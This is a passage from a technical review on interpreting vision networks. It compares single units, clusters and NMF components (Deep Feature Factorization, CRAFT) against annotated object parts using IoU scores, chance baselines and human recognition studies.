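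The two results are compatible because Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest activations, while Network Dissection includes every annotated image. A few striking images can make almost any direction look interpretable. In one case from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for a random mixture of units looked like a highly consistent set of heads, but over the whole dataset the mixture had a lower IoU with heads than the best single unit did.

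Evidence that does not depend on annotated concepts also favours the units. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Their units match one another better than chance, and rotating one network's axes makes the match worse. Training therefore tends to find similar axes each time, whether or not people have names for them.

Training choices can weaken this tendency. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization, a common step that rescales each unit's activations during training, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but interpretability fell considerably. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) similarly concludes that the choice of axes matters, but that networks can reach the same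 accuracy with different sets of axes.

### Parts found by clustering

A single unit may detect parts better than a random mixture of units but worse than a well-chosen mixture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, looked for better mixtures in a VGG network. They cropped photographs to objects from six vehicle categories, scaled each cell's list of activations to length one, and grouped the lists with k-means, separately for each category. Each cluster centre can involve many units, and the distance between a cell's activations and the centre serves as the detection score.

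For each part, the best cluster was compared with the best single unit. A detection counted as correct if it fell within 56 pixels (a quarter of the image's shorter side) of the annotated position.

| Test | Best single unit (mean AP) | Best cluster (mean AP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, 7 labelled points | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Motorbikes, 4 labelled points | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Cars, 35 parts | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Aeroplanes, 17 parts | 0.28 | 0.37 |

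Detectors trained with labels scored 0.58 out of a perfect 1 on the seven points for cars, so neither clusters nor units captured everything the layer contained about those points. The advantage of clusters over units doesn't come from having more candidates. When the researchers had only 64 clusters to choose from, compared with 512 units, the clusters' mean score on the seven points was still 0.40.

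The comparison favours the clusters in other ways. They came from photographs of a single category, whereas the units had to help classify 1,000 ImageNet categories. Wang and colleagues also made the 35-part annotations themselves, because the existing points covered too little of each vehicle. Some of their parts are views or combinations, such as "front bumper and ground", which resemble recurring image patterns more than parts people would list. The clusters' gain on the older labelled points is smaller but is more convincing evidence that they detect semantic parts.

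The clusters didn't correspond one-to-one with parts either. Many responded to two, three or four parts that look alike, such as a car's side and front windows. Others marked the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains. Often, several clusters covered different pieces of the same part.

### Learning how many units a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used labels to learn the best combination of units for each Broden concept. They kept Network Dissection's threshold Tⱼ for each unit j and predicted that a position belongs to the concept if

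Σⱼ wⱼ · 1[aⱼ > Tⱼ] > 0.

The bracketed term is 1 if unit j is above its threshold and 0 otherwise, so the prediction is a weighted vote among the active units. Giving one unit a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0 reproduces the single-unit test.

In conv5 of AlexNet, the learned combination of units matched or beat the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts when the task was to outline the concept, and for 88.1% when the task was only to say whether the concept was present in the image. High percentages are expected, because the single unit is a special case of the combination and the weights should seldom do worse. However, Fong and Vedaldi computed the scores on images they had not used to learn the weights, and most failures involved concepts with few training examples or very small objects. The size of the gain is more informative than these percentages, with combinations scoring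 about two to four times as high as single units in networks trained with labels.

Fong and Vedaldi then limited how many units could be used. For outlining, performance peaked at 8 units for parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. They attribute the drop in performance on parts with more units to unstable training on small regions. A better training method might have made use of more than eight, so the peak doesn't establish that parts have especially compact codes.

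Units also responded to several concepts. One conv5 unit was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, though it could still reasonably have the single meaning "torso of a farm animal". A more serious problem is that single-unit detectors often miss the object. On many images of a dog or a train, the best unit's region did not overlap the object at all, often because no activation passed the threshold.

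Each concept's learned weights form a direction in the space of units, so the directions for different concepts can also be compared. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, "wheel" and "bicycle" scored 0.86, and "dog" and "muzzle" scored 0.73. Even the best combination of units for a part may therefore not distinguish it well from the whole object.

Individual units still provide some information about these combinations. For 82% of concepts in conv5, a unit's own IoU was significantly correlated with its weight in the combination after negative weights were set to zero. Units that resemble wheel detectors help detect wheels, but most of them don't detect wheels alone.

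### Better than random but still a poor basis

A basis is a set of axes for describing activations. The rotation test compares the units with a random basis. Wang and colleagues, like Fong and Vedaldi, instead compare them with directions chosen to fit the data. A simple calculation shows how units can do better than a random basis but worse than fitted directions.

Suppose a "leg" component uses eight of 256 units equally and no others. Scaled to length one, it has eight entries of 1/√8 ≈ 0.35. The match between two directions of length one is their dot product, which is 1 when they are identical.

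| Axes | Best match with "leg" |
|---|---|
| 256 random directions | about 0.18 |
| The 256 units | 0.35 |
| A basis that includes the component itself | 1 |

The best unit matches the component about twice as well as the best random direction does, so a random rotation would make the layer look less interpretable. But seven other units carry equal shares of the component, so someone who looks at only one unit will miss most of the evidence for a leg.

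*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) tests whether a better rotation exists by searching, without concept labels, for one in which each position activates only a few of the new axes. Random rotations reduce interpretability, but intermediate layers were more interpretable on these axes than on the original units, according to extended versions of earlier measures.

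### Unit-level tests on newer networks

To repeat these tests on a vision transformer, researchers must first decide what counts as a unit. One option is a single coordinate read across all patch tokens. Network Dissection does not originally support transformers, so *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts it by arranging each coordinate's values as a grid of patches. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) instead treats each combination of token and coordinate as a neuron, which gives up to 197 × 768 = 151,296 neurons. Each of these neurons is tied to one place in the image, so it can't track a horse's head from one position to another.

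In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label units in four vision transformers. CLIP-Dissect takes the images that most activate a unit and uses a model trained on images and text to find the word that best fits them. Colours dominated the early layers, while objects, animals and plants became common in the later ones, which extends older findings about layers in convolutional networks to transformers. However, CLIP-Dissect uses whole images and ignores where the unit is active, so a unit for snouts and a unit for entire dogs could both receive the label "dog". The study also had no separate category for parts, so it leaves open whether single units detect them.

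The labels can also be unstable. In an example from *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations*, CLIP-Dissect labeled one unit "python", then "sculpture", then "reptiles", then "python" again as the number of images rose from 100 to 50,000.

Longer training may make part units rarer. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares two versions of ResNet-50. The more extensively trained version had more units for animals and fewer for animal parts. Better networks therefore might not exceed the count of 34 detectable parts in AlexNet.

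In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied subspaces, which are groups of directions, rather than single units. They tested whether two functions could be separated by only sorting units into groups, by rotating the axes, or by also stretching and skewing them. In vision networks, an image's content and artistic style occupied separable subspaces even though the same units contributed to both. They measured this by checking whether the nearest images in each subspace shared the same content or the same style.

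Their clearest comparison of the three levels used small recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, trained on several cognitive tasks. The researchers removed the units or directions assigned to one task and computed an index that is high when performance drops only on that task. In networks whose units used softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is never negative, the index was 0.59 for groups of units and 0.73 after a rotation. In networks that used tanh, which can be negative, it was 0.00 for units, 0.37 after a rotation, and 0.47 with stretching and skewing as well.

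Softplus and tanh both act on each unit separately, so this property alone can't explain why functions sometimes line up with units. The range of values a unit can take may also matter, which would be a reason for caution about transformer tokens, whose values, like tanh outputs, can be negative. The networks were small and the tasks didn't involve object parts, so this is only a suggestion. No study seems to have counted detectors for each part in transformer units, as Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did for AlexNet.

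## Whether NMF components of deep features match annotated parts

Wang and colleagues found that clusters in a VGG network detect parts better than single units do, but clustering assigns each grid cell to only one pattern. NMF allows a mixture, so a cell over a horse's knee can contain some "leg" and some "grass". The uniqueness theorems don't guarantee that NMF components of deep activations are true parts, so researchers have compared the components with annotated outlines. The main comparison dates from 2018, and its results depend heavily on how the researchers turned heat maps into masks and labeled them.

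### Factorizing activations instead of pixels

In 2017, Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann, in *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, applied NMF to the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, one photograph at a time. They used a variant called elastic NMF, which adds two penalties to the squared error:

½‖A − ZDᵀ‖² + γλ(‖Z‖₁ + ‖D‖₁) + ½γ(1 − λ)(‖Z‖² + ‖D‖²), with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0.

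The first penalty sums the entries and pushes small ones to zero. The second sums their squares and discourages very large ones. The researcher sets the penalties' overall strength, γ, and the balance between them, λ. Five components per photograph were enough to account for 95% of the variation in the activations for a collection of cars, and seven for a mixed collection of street scenes.

Neither penalty involves position, but the heat maps were still compact blobs. Kolouri and colleagues cut out the patches under these blobs and grouped them by the network's average activations in several layers. Some groups contained wheels, legs or hands, and others contained roads or construction cranes. Each photograph had its own D, so photographs didn't share components, and only the grouping connected them. The researchers judged the regions by eye and didn't compare them with part outlines.

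Collins and colleagues used one D for a whole set of images, so each component has the same meaning in all of them. Their method, Deep Feature Factorization (DFF), works as follows:

1. Collect images of one kind of object, such as cows, and run them through a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs.
2. Stack the outputs of a deep convolutional layer into the activation matrix A.
3. Choose k and compute Z and D with Lee and Seung's updates.
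4. Turn each column of Z into one heat map per image and enlarge the maps.
5. For each component, mark the positions above the 75th percentile of its values across all the images.
6. Give the component one or more part labels and compute its IoU with those parts.

The first four steps don't use part annotations, but someone must sort the images by category beforehand. A component found this way is a pattern within images of cows, so the result doesn't show whether the same component would mark heads in other animals.

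In some tests, Collins and colleagues also refined the heat maps with a conditional random field, which moves a region's borders toward edges in the photograph. The refined scores therefore depend on the photograph's colours and edges as well as the network's activations.

### From a whole gymnast to arms and legs

The first test used iCoseg, a collection of 38 sets of photographs. Each set shows the same objects on a single occasion. Collins and colleagues chose five sets (elephants, the Taj Mahal, pyramids, a gymnast and the Statue of Liberty) and drew the part outlines themselves. They factorized each set several times, with a larger k each time. For the gymnast, the components matched these parts (IoU in percent):

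| k | Matched parts and IoU |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whole body 43 |
| 2 | Torso and waist 35; arms, legs and head 20 |
| 3 | Torso and waist 38; arms and head 22; legs 33 |
| 4 | Torso and waist 40; torso, arms and head 33; legs 37; background 14 |

The new component at k = 4 marked the beam. The legs component covered the gymnast's legs in several poses, which a component made of pixels could not do. Pyramids and the Taj Mahal aren't ImageNet categories, so the network also grouped corresponding regions of objects it hadn't been trained to classify.

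Collins and colleagues conclude that the network's features form a hierarchy in which the body contains limbs and the limbs contain arms and legs. *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, a later thesis from the same university, makes the same claim. But NMF components can change completely with k, the number of components, so the nesting is an observation about these images, and it isn't always exact. With four components for the elephants, one matched the torso, back and head together, while two others matched the head and the torso separately.

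To compare layers and networks, Collins and colleagues averaged each component's IoU with the part it matched best. This average was highest when k, the number of components, was between 3 and 5. They explain that with more components, the heat maps begin to separate regions that the annotators had labeled as one part, such as the ankle and the thigh.

Scores were similar across the VGG networks, with or without batch normalization, but distinctly lower for ResNet-101. Batch normalization alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, but a coarser grid might. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the last layer of ResNet-101 has 7 × 7 cells, compared with 14 × 14 for VGG, so a single cell can cover a whole hand or foot.

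The iCoseg sets are also an easy test of recurrence. Some sets have only five photographs, and all the photographs in a set show the same individuals on the same day, so a component can recur by tracking one gymnast's clothing.

### Cows and horses in PASCAL-Part

PASCAL-Part is a harder test because its photographs show different animals in different places. Collins and colleagues factorized each category separately, with 104 to 675 images per category. For cows and horses, they used three components and compared the results with three supervised methods, which had learned from part annotations (IoU in percent):

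| Method | Cow: head | Cow: neck and torso | Cow: legs | Horse: head | Horse: neck and torso | Horse: legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part boxes with object outlines (supervised) | 26.8 | 53.8 | 11.2 | 37.3 | 60.4 | 27.5 |
| Part masks with object outlines (supervised) | 33.2 | 56.7 | 11.3 | 41.8 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| Compositional model (supervised) | 41.6 | 61.0 | 31.0 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 38.2 |
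| DFF | 40.5 | 59.5 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 54.8 | 28.9 |
| DFF with refined borders | 45.2 | 58.9 | 24.6 | 31.1 | 53.2 | 28.8 |

On cows, DFF came within two points of the best supervised method for the head and for the neck and torso. On horses, it scored below all three supervised methods for both parts. For legs, it scored between the compositional model and the two simpler methods on both animals. This is a good result for a method that was not trained on part outlines, although the supervised methods date from 2015 and are weak by later standards.

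In a related test, the method's accuracy varied widely by category. Collins and colleagues set k = 1, drew a box around the largest connected region of the heat map, and counted it as correct if its IoU with the object's box exceeded 0.5. Across 20 categories of PASCAL VOC 2007, the method was correct on an average of 43% of images, slightly better than the best earlier method at 42%. Its accuracy was 79% for cats but only 4% for chairs, so it is unlikely to find parts such as chair legs.

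### What a mask of fixed size can score

Every mask in step 5 covers about a quarter of the total image area, however large or small the part is. Let m be the share of the area that the mask covers and p the share that the part covers, both counted over all images. The overlap can't exceed the smaller of the two shares, so the highest possible IoU is the smaller share divided by the larger one. If the mask consisted of random pixels, the expected overlap would be mp and the IoU would be about

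mp / (m + p − mp).

With m = 0.25, this gives the following values:

| Part's share of the area | Highest possible IoU (%) | IoU of a random mask (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 40 | 7.7 |
| 20% | 80 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 100 | 14.3 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 |

The last column approaches 25 as the part grows to fill the image, but never exceeds it. Any IoU above 25 therefore beats a random mask, whatever the part's size. Five of the six unrefined DFF scores for cows and horses are above 25. The sixth, 21.6 for cows' legs, would equal the random score only if legs filled 61% of the area, so it clearly beats a random mask too.

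The middle column matters most for small parts. Collins and colleagues mention a component that consistently highlighted aeroplane wheels but had a low IoU, which they attribute to the coarse heat map. The fixed threshold would have lowered the score even with a perfectly sharp map.

A small mask also cannot score high on a large object. With k = 1, DFF scored 41 on the whole Taj Mahal, while two specialised methods scored 89 and 91. If the building filled 60% of each photograph, a mask covering 25% of the photograph could not score above 42.

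The threshold may also have influenced the best value of k. If each mask covers a quarter of the image, four masks can fill it without overlapping, but eight must overlap even if their components don't. Average IoU would then fall as k grew beyond four, however many parts the object had. Collins and colleagues cite another reason for the fall, the annotators' level of detail, but their scores don't distinguish between the two.

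### A baseline inside the animal

Random pixels are a lenient baseline because a component could beat them by finding the cow without distinguishing its head from its torso. A stricter baseline is a mask of the same size placed at random within the cow.

Computing this baseline requires the sizes of the parts, which Collins and colleagues don't report. Suppose cows fill 40% of the area, with 12% for the head, 22% for the neck and torso, and 6% for the legs. A mask covering 25% of the image and lying entirely on the cow would overlap the head by 0.25 × 12/40 = 0.075. The union would be 0.25 + 0.12 − 0.075 = 0.295, for an IoU of 25%. The same calculation for the other parts gives:

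| Part of the cow | Random mask in the image (%) | Random mask on the cow (%) | DFF (%) | Highest possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 9 | 25 | 40.5 | 48 |
| Neck and torso | 13 | 41 | 59.5 | 88 |
| Legs | 5 | 14 | 21.6 | 24 |

Given these sizes, all three components do more than locate the cow. The score for legs is the lowest but the closest to its maximum. A mask that doesn't distinguish parts would score 41 on the neck and torso, where the score is highest.

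The scores for the horse's head and legs, 28.9 each, are harder to interpret. Because the score pools pixels over all images, a few close-ups can make heads a large share of the total. If horses filled 35% of the area and their heads 14%, a random mask on the horse would score 34 for the head, above DFF's 28.9. If horses filled 40% and their heads only 8%, the random mask would score 18. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether the horse component distinguishes the head from the rest of the animal.

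Even this baseline does not rule out matches that come from position alone. A component that always marks the middle of an animal would match torsos well without any information about torsos. Researchers could test for this by keeping each mask's shape but breaking its link to the annotations, for example by shifting the part masks. A raw IoU is also weak evidence on its own. Tredowicz and colleagues report results for whole objects in which one heat-map method reached an IoU of 24% with the annotated beagle, although its precision was only 1.04 times the base rate.

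### Merged labels and labels assigned by eye

Collins and colleagues used the automatic one of their two labelling methods for iCoseg and five more PASCAL-Part categories (aeroplanes, birds, cars, motorbikes and cats). They gave each component the label of every part that was more than half covered by the component's mask, counted over all images. They then merged those parts into one region and computed the IoU between that region and the mask.

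A random mask would cover only a quarter of each part, so any component that receives a label this way matches its part better than random pixels would, even if its score is very low. The wheel component for cars, for example, had an IoU of 9 with k = 4. Because it covered more than half of the wheels' area, this score implies that wheels fill between 2% and 5% of the images. The highest possible IoU was then between 9 and 20, so the component reached at least about half of the maximum.

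Merging is harmless when one part contains another. One cat component received the labels "eye", "head", "neck" and "nose", and it would make little sense to count the head as an error just because the nose is outlined separately. But one bird component received "beak", "eye", "head", "neck" and "torso", with an IoU of 30, and one aeroplane component received "body", "stern", "tail" and "wing", with an IoU of 49. These merged regions contain most of the object, so the scores show that the components found birds and aeroplanes but are very weak evidence that the components distinguish parts.

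The rule can also give the same label to components that mark different regions. With three components for motorbikes, one marked the upper halves of wheels and another marked the lower halves, but both were labeled "wheel", with scores of 30 and 29. Neither could have scored much above 50, even with perfect edges, because each covers only half of the annotated region.

The labels and the scores also come from the same images, so the labels partly fit chance patterns in each set. The effect is small for a category with hundreds of images, but it could be large for an iCoseg set of five.

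For cows and horses, Collins and colleagues instead chose the labels by eye, from the heat maps of five images out of about 140. Unlike with the automatic rule, the annotations of the other 135 or so images didn't influence the labels, which is an advantage. But there were three components (k = 3) and three labels, so every component got a label, even if it fit none of them. No one checked whether a second person would assign the same labels.

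### Later scores on the same dataset

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) used PASCAL-Part to score nine concept-based explanation methods. Two of them, ICE and CRAFT, use NMF. ICE factorizes feature maps, as DFF does, and CRAFT factorizes the activations of whole crops. With 20 components per category in a ResNet-50, the average IoU with an annotated part was 0.115 for ICE and 0.065 for CRAFT. The researchers' own method scored highest, at only 0.152.

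These values are much lower than the 0.41 for cows' heads, but the procedures differ in almost every step. Pham and colleagues computed the IoU image by image and didn't merge parts. They built their masks from attributions, which trace how much each pixel contributes to a component, instead of enlarging a heat map. They also used many more components, a different network and different categories. The lower scores therefore don't contradict the earlier ones. It is also unclear whether the lower scores exceed chance, because the comparison had no baseline. A random mask covering 10% of an image would have an IoU of only 0.034 with a part covering 5%, and 0.053 with a part covering 10%.

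Another of their measures is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the object's box. It was 36% for ICE and 41% for CRAFT, compared with 84% for the researchers' own method. Most of what the NMF components responded to thus lay outside the box, which suggests that many of them represented backgrounds. (How far below chance these figures are depends on how much of the image the boxes fill.)

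Pham and colleagues also measured "pureness", which is meant to be lower when a component concentrates on one part. They computed −Σ Oᵢ log Oᵢ, where Oᵢ is the share of the component's attribution that falls on part i. CRAFT scored 0.48 and ICE 0.98. But the shares don't have to add up to 1, because attribution outside all the parts isn't counted. A component with 50% of its attribution on each of two parts scores 0.69, while one with 1% on each of two parts and 98% on the background scores 0.09. CRAFT's lower score is therefore not good evidence that its components match single parts.

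*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* also compares a new method with three NMF methods, including ICE and CRAFT, and describes the regions those three highlight as coarse and unnamed. That description comes from researchers promoting an alternative, but it is consistent with the blobs that Collins and colleagues reported.

### Error, sparsity and stability

Other studies ask whether NMF is a better way to factorize activations than PCA or k-means, without using part annotations. Besides reconstruction error, on which NMF came close to PCA, Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured how many strengths in Z are zero and how much the components change when the images change. For the last measure, they ran each method on different subsets of 1,000 images, paired up the most similar components, and computed how far each pair differed. The results for ResNet-50 were:

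| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zeros in Z | Change between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

NMF came second on every measure, and the methods ranked in the same order in two other convolutional networks. Fel, Boutin and colleagues regard NMF as a good compromise. PCA components depend heavily on which images the researcher chooses, so they are a poor basis for claims about the network. K-means components are the most stable but reconstruct the activations worst.

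The sparsity figure is less favourable to NMF than it may seem. K-means uses exactly one component per row, so its 0.95 share of zeros implies 20 components. With NMF's share of 0.44, an average row had about 11 active components. A person would have trouble reading a sum of 11 components as a short list of parts. In the other two networks, the average was six or seven.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues also argue that PCA may miss a dog's head when used to explain the category "dog", because PCA captures variation and the head is present in every photograph. This argument is good if each row of A describes a whole image, as in their experiment, but weaker if each row describes one grid cell, because the head is then present in some rows and absent from others.

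Pham and colleagues made a similar comparison for their own classifier, which stores features on the surface of a three-dimensional box, and chose k-means. Accuracy was almost the same with all three methods (99.25% to 99.39%), but k-means was the sparsest and preserved the distribution of the features best, while NMF preserved it worst. The trade-off that favours NMF for ordinary activations may therefore not hold for every kind of feature.

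### Parts among hundreds of components

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) counted part components directly in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. They factorized the last convolutional layer of several networks and labelled the components with Network Dissection, again with an IoU cutoff of 0.04. Unlike in DFF, they used images of all kinds together, so a component had to describe a pattern across the whole dataset. The counts below are for three quarters as many components as the layer has units, with the number of different concepts in parentheses.

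| Network and training task | Method | Components | With any label | Parts | Objects | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, objects | NMF | 384 | 215 (81) | 33 (15) | 109 (31) | 45 (18) |
| | PCA | 384 | 346 (32) | 72 (5) | 171 (11) | 97 (13) |
| Inception-v3, objects | NMF | 1,536 | 727 (151) | 14 (5) | 325 (44) | 174 (42) |
| | PCA | 1,536 | 291 (50) | 60 (2) | 58 (15) | 155 (26) |
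| ResNet-18, scenes | NMF | 384 | 339 (175) | 7 (4) | 94 (42) | 47 (26) |
| | PCA | 384 | 173 (64) | 5 (2) | 22 (13) | 117 (32) |
| ResNet-50, actions | NMF | 1,536 | 928 (197) | 18 (5) | 214 (32) | 308 (31) |
| | PCA | 1,536 | 692 (46) | 5 (2) | 15 (9) | 657 (29) |

(Most of the remaining labels were scenes and, in the last network, actions.)

Only about 2% of the labelled NMF components matched parts in three of the four networks, compared with 15% in VGG16. Collins and colleagues also got better results with VGG than with ResNet-101. Even in VGG16, the 33 components covered only 15 of the 234 annotated parts.

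NMF found more different parts than PCA in every network. In two networks, more PCA components than NMF components matched a part, but the PCA components repeated the same few parts. In Inception-v3, 60 PCA components matched only two different parts in total. The number of different parts is more informative than the number of matching components, because a component that responds to large areas of many images can pass an overlap cutoff of 0.04 with whichever common concept overlaps it most.

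However, NMF did not clearly beat the network's own units. The 512 units of VGG16 matched 14 different parts, and the 384 NMF components matched 15. In ResNet-18, the units matched eight different parts and NMF matched four. In each of the other two networks, the units and NMF both matched five. The average IoU in VGG16 was 0.06 for NMF, PCA and the units.

Two choices in this experiment made it hard for NMF to do better. The first was the large number of components. As Doumanoglou and colleagues point out, if k equals the number of units, NMF can reproduce A perfectly by setting Z = A and making each component a single unit. Here k was three quarters of the number of units, so there was still little need to combine units into larger patterns. In the cow experiment, three components had to summarise 512 units.

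To save computation, Doumanoglou and colleagues also averaged each feature map down to a 2 × 2 grid before fitting NMF. Each row of the matrix therefore described a quarter of an image, which often mixed a cow's head, its neck and the grass beneath it. NMF needs rows that contain a single part in order to separate small parts, and there were almost none. The counts are therefore good evidence against expecting parts from a large, general factorization of this kind, but weak evidence about DFF.

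### Activations with negative values

All of these NMF results come from convolutional networks with non-negative activations. Doumanoglou and colleagues left NMF out of their tests on EfficientNet, which is also convolutional, because its activation function, SiLU, can return negative numbers. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) describes the same problem with transformers, which use a similar function called GELU.

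One remedy is to make the activations nonnegative first, but Barez and colleagues warn that this may distort their structure. Adding a constant to every unit removes the negative values, but it also removes the zeros that make a factorization unique. Like the torso in the Swimmer images, the constant can then end up in any component. Replacing negative values with zero keeps some zeros but discards any information the negative values carried.

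Most researchers therefore change the method. Kondapaneni and colleagues used NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for vision transformers. Semi-NMF keeps Z non-negative, so a heat map still never shows a negative amount of a part. The survey *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization in Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) traces semi-NMF to k-means. If every row of Z had a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, semi-NMF would be k-means. Allowing other non-negative strengths lets one cell belong to several clusters.

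Semi-NMF brings back some cancelling, as when (2, −1) and (−1, 2) add up to (1, 1). It also loses the outer limit that can make NMF unique. In the first four-pixel example, the images correspond to the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the only non-negative components that fit lie along the two axes. If components can have negative entries, (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) fit just as well:

(1, 0) = 4/3 × (1, −0.5) + 2/3 × (−0.5, 1).

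The other two points also have non-negative strengths, and infinitely many wider pairs of components would give non-negative strengths too. Semi-NMF therefore needs a further rule to determine the parts, even with data that would determine them under NMF.

*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) adds such a rule for models that process both images and text. Its penalty λ‖z‖₁ favours small total strengths. If all components have length one, the point (1, 0) needs a total strength of 1 with the original components and about 2.2 with the wider pair, so the penalty favours the original ones. But like minimum-volume NMF, the method returns mixtures if the data contain only mixtures.

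Convex NMF instead requires each component to be a combination of rows of A with non-negative weights, which in the stricter version add up to 1. This allows negative activations and makes the components easier to explain, because a researcher can show the cells that contribute most to each one. However, a component can't separate parts that always occur together in the data. In the second four-pixel example, the images are (2, 2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Any non-negative combination of them is positive in all four pixels, so convex NMF can't return the left half (1, 1, 0, 0). Similarly, if every cell that covers a hoof also covers grass, the hoof component will include grass.

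How well these variants recover object parts is largely unknown. Kondapaneni and colleagues used theirs to compare networks. Barez and colleagues report a 2026 result in which semi-NMF was competitive with sparse autoencoders, but only in small evaluations. They note that large systematic comparisons are still rare.

PartImageNet would suit such a test because its 158 categories share part labels, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored plain NMF on it against a chance baseline. The closest comparison is for a different method, in *DisParQ* by Pardyl and colleagues, where a part's nearest match had the same part label 79.7% of the time. A baseline that used only which part labels occur together reached 43.9%. A similar baseline for NMF would show how much of its agreement with part labels comes from the components themselves.

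## Whether people can recognise what a component stands for

Overlap scores depend on outlines that annotators drew in advance. A component for the upper halves of wheels cannot match an outline of the whole wheel, although someone might recognise it at once from its heat maps. Researchers can test recognition directly by showing people the images that activate a unit or component and checking whether they can tell what the images have in common.

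### The two-choice task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the test that most later studies use. A trial for one unit works as follows:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate the unit on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it least on the other.
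2. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The participant picks the photograph that belongs with the strongly activating set.

In the first experiment, ten people judged units of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, and chose correctly in 92% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. When the reference images were synthetic pictures that an algorithm had adjusted to activate the unit as much as possible, accuracy was 82%. Without reference images, it was close to 50%. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between those who knew about convolutional networks and those who didn't.

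To Borowski and colleagues, looking at the images, the easy units seemed to show clear object parts or shapes, but they were often surprised when participants chose correctly. Three participants said that the weakly activating images had played an important role in their decisions, which later turned out to be a sign of a flaw in the task.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the task with more than 1,900 participants on 767 units from nine networks. Participants' accuracy with natural reference images was about 80% for every network. It was slightly lower for the newest designs, including a vision transformer, than for GoogLeNet.

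These figures describe only the extremes of a unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme photographs in the middle. Accuracy fell sharply, even when the strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more than 99% of all images did. With synthetic reference images, accuracy fell almost to chance. People who recognise a unit's top images may therefore still be unable to predict how it responds to ordinary ones.

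*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) used a different version of the task. Researchers showed 323 online participants two copies of the same photograph, each with a different region covered, and asked which copy would still activate the unit more. Participants had to know where in the photograph the pattern was, so the task is closer to a test for parts. However, the study covered single units and did not compare them with components.

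### CRAFT and its user studies

Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, developed the NMF method that later experiments compared with units. It differs from Deep Feature Factorization in what each row of A describes:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a category, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut them into crops, enlarge each crop to the network's input size, and run it through the network.
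3. Average each feature map over its positions, so that each crop gives one row of A.
4. Factorize A with NMF and look at the crops in which each component is strongest.

For "chain saw", the crops appeared to show two parts of the saw, the engine and the blade, but also a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

Averaging discards positions within a crop, so locating a component in a new photograph takes another step. Fel and colleagues keep D fixed and find the non-negative strengths that best rebuild the photograph's activations. These strengths are the solution of a minimisation, so no simple formula shows how they depend on each pixel. The researchers calculate that dependence from the conditions the solution must satisfy and display it as a heat map.

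CRAFT can also split a component that people find hard to understand. Late layers tend to merge the patterns of one category, because the network has to give all of that category's images the same label. Fel and colleagues therefore take the 10% of crops in which the component is strongest, compute their activations in an earlier layer, and factorize those activations into sub-components.

The participants were 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. In the intruder test, they saw five crops from one category and had to find the one that came from a different component. In the preference test, they saw a crop that belonged to both a component and one of its sub-components, and chose which group it fitted better.

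| Test | Guessing | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, original components | 20% | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Intruder found, sub-components | 20% | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Sub-component's group preferred | 50% | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The intruder test is good evidence that the components are coherent. All five crops belong to one category, so nobody can find the intruder just by noticing that it shows a different animal. The benefit of splitting is less certain, since the improvement was significant for non-experts (p = 0.043) but not for experts (p = 0.18). The preference test adds little, because a crop will usually fit a narrow group of similar crops better than a broad one, whether or not anyone can say what the narrow group shows. Neither test included single units.

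A third study measured whether explanations help people predict a network's output. Participants studied images together with the network's predictions and an explanation, and then predicted its output for new images. Averaging the accuracies over the three sessions gives the following (in percent):

| Task | No explanation | Best ordinary heat map | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6 | 82.5 | 94.5 |
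| Leaves of different plants | 75.2 | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9 | 60.0 | 52.2 |

(An ordinary heat map marks the pixels that matter to the output without separating them into components.)

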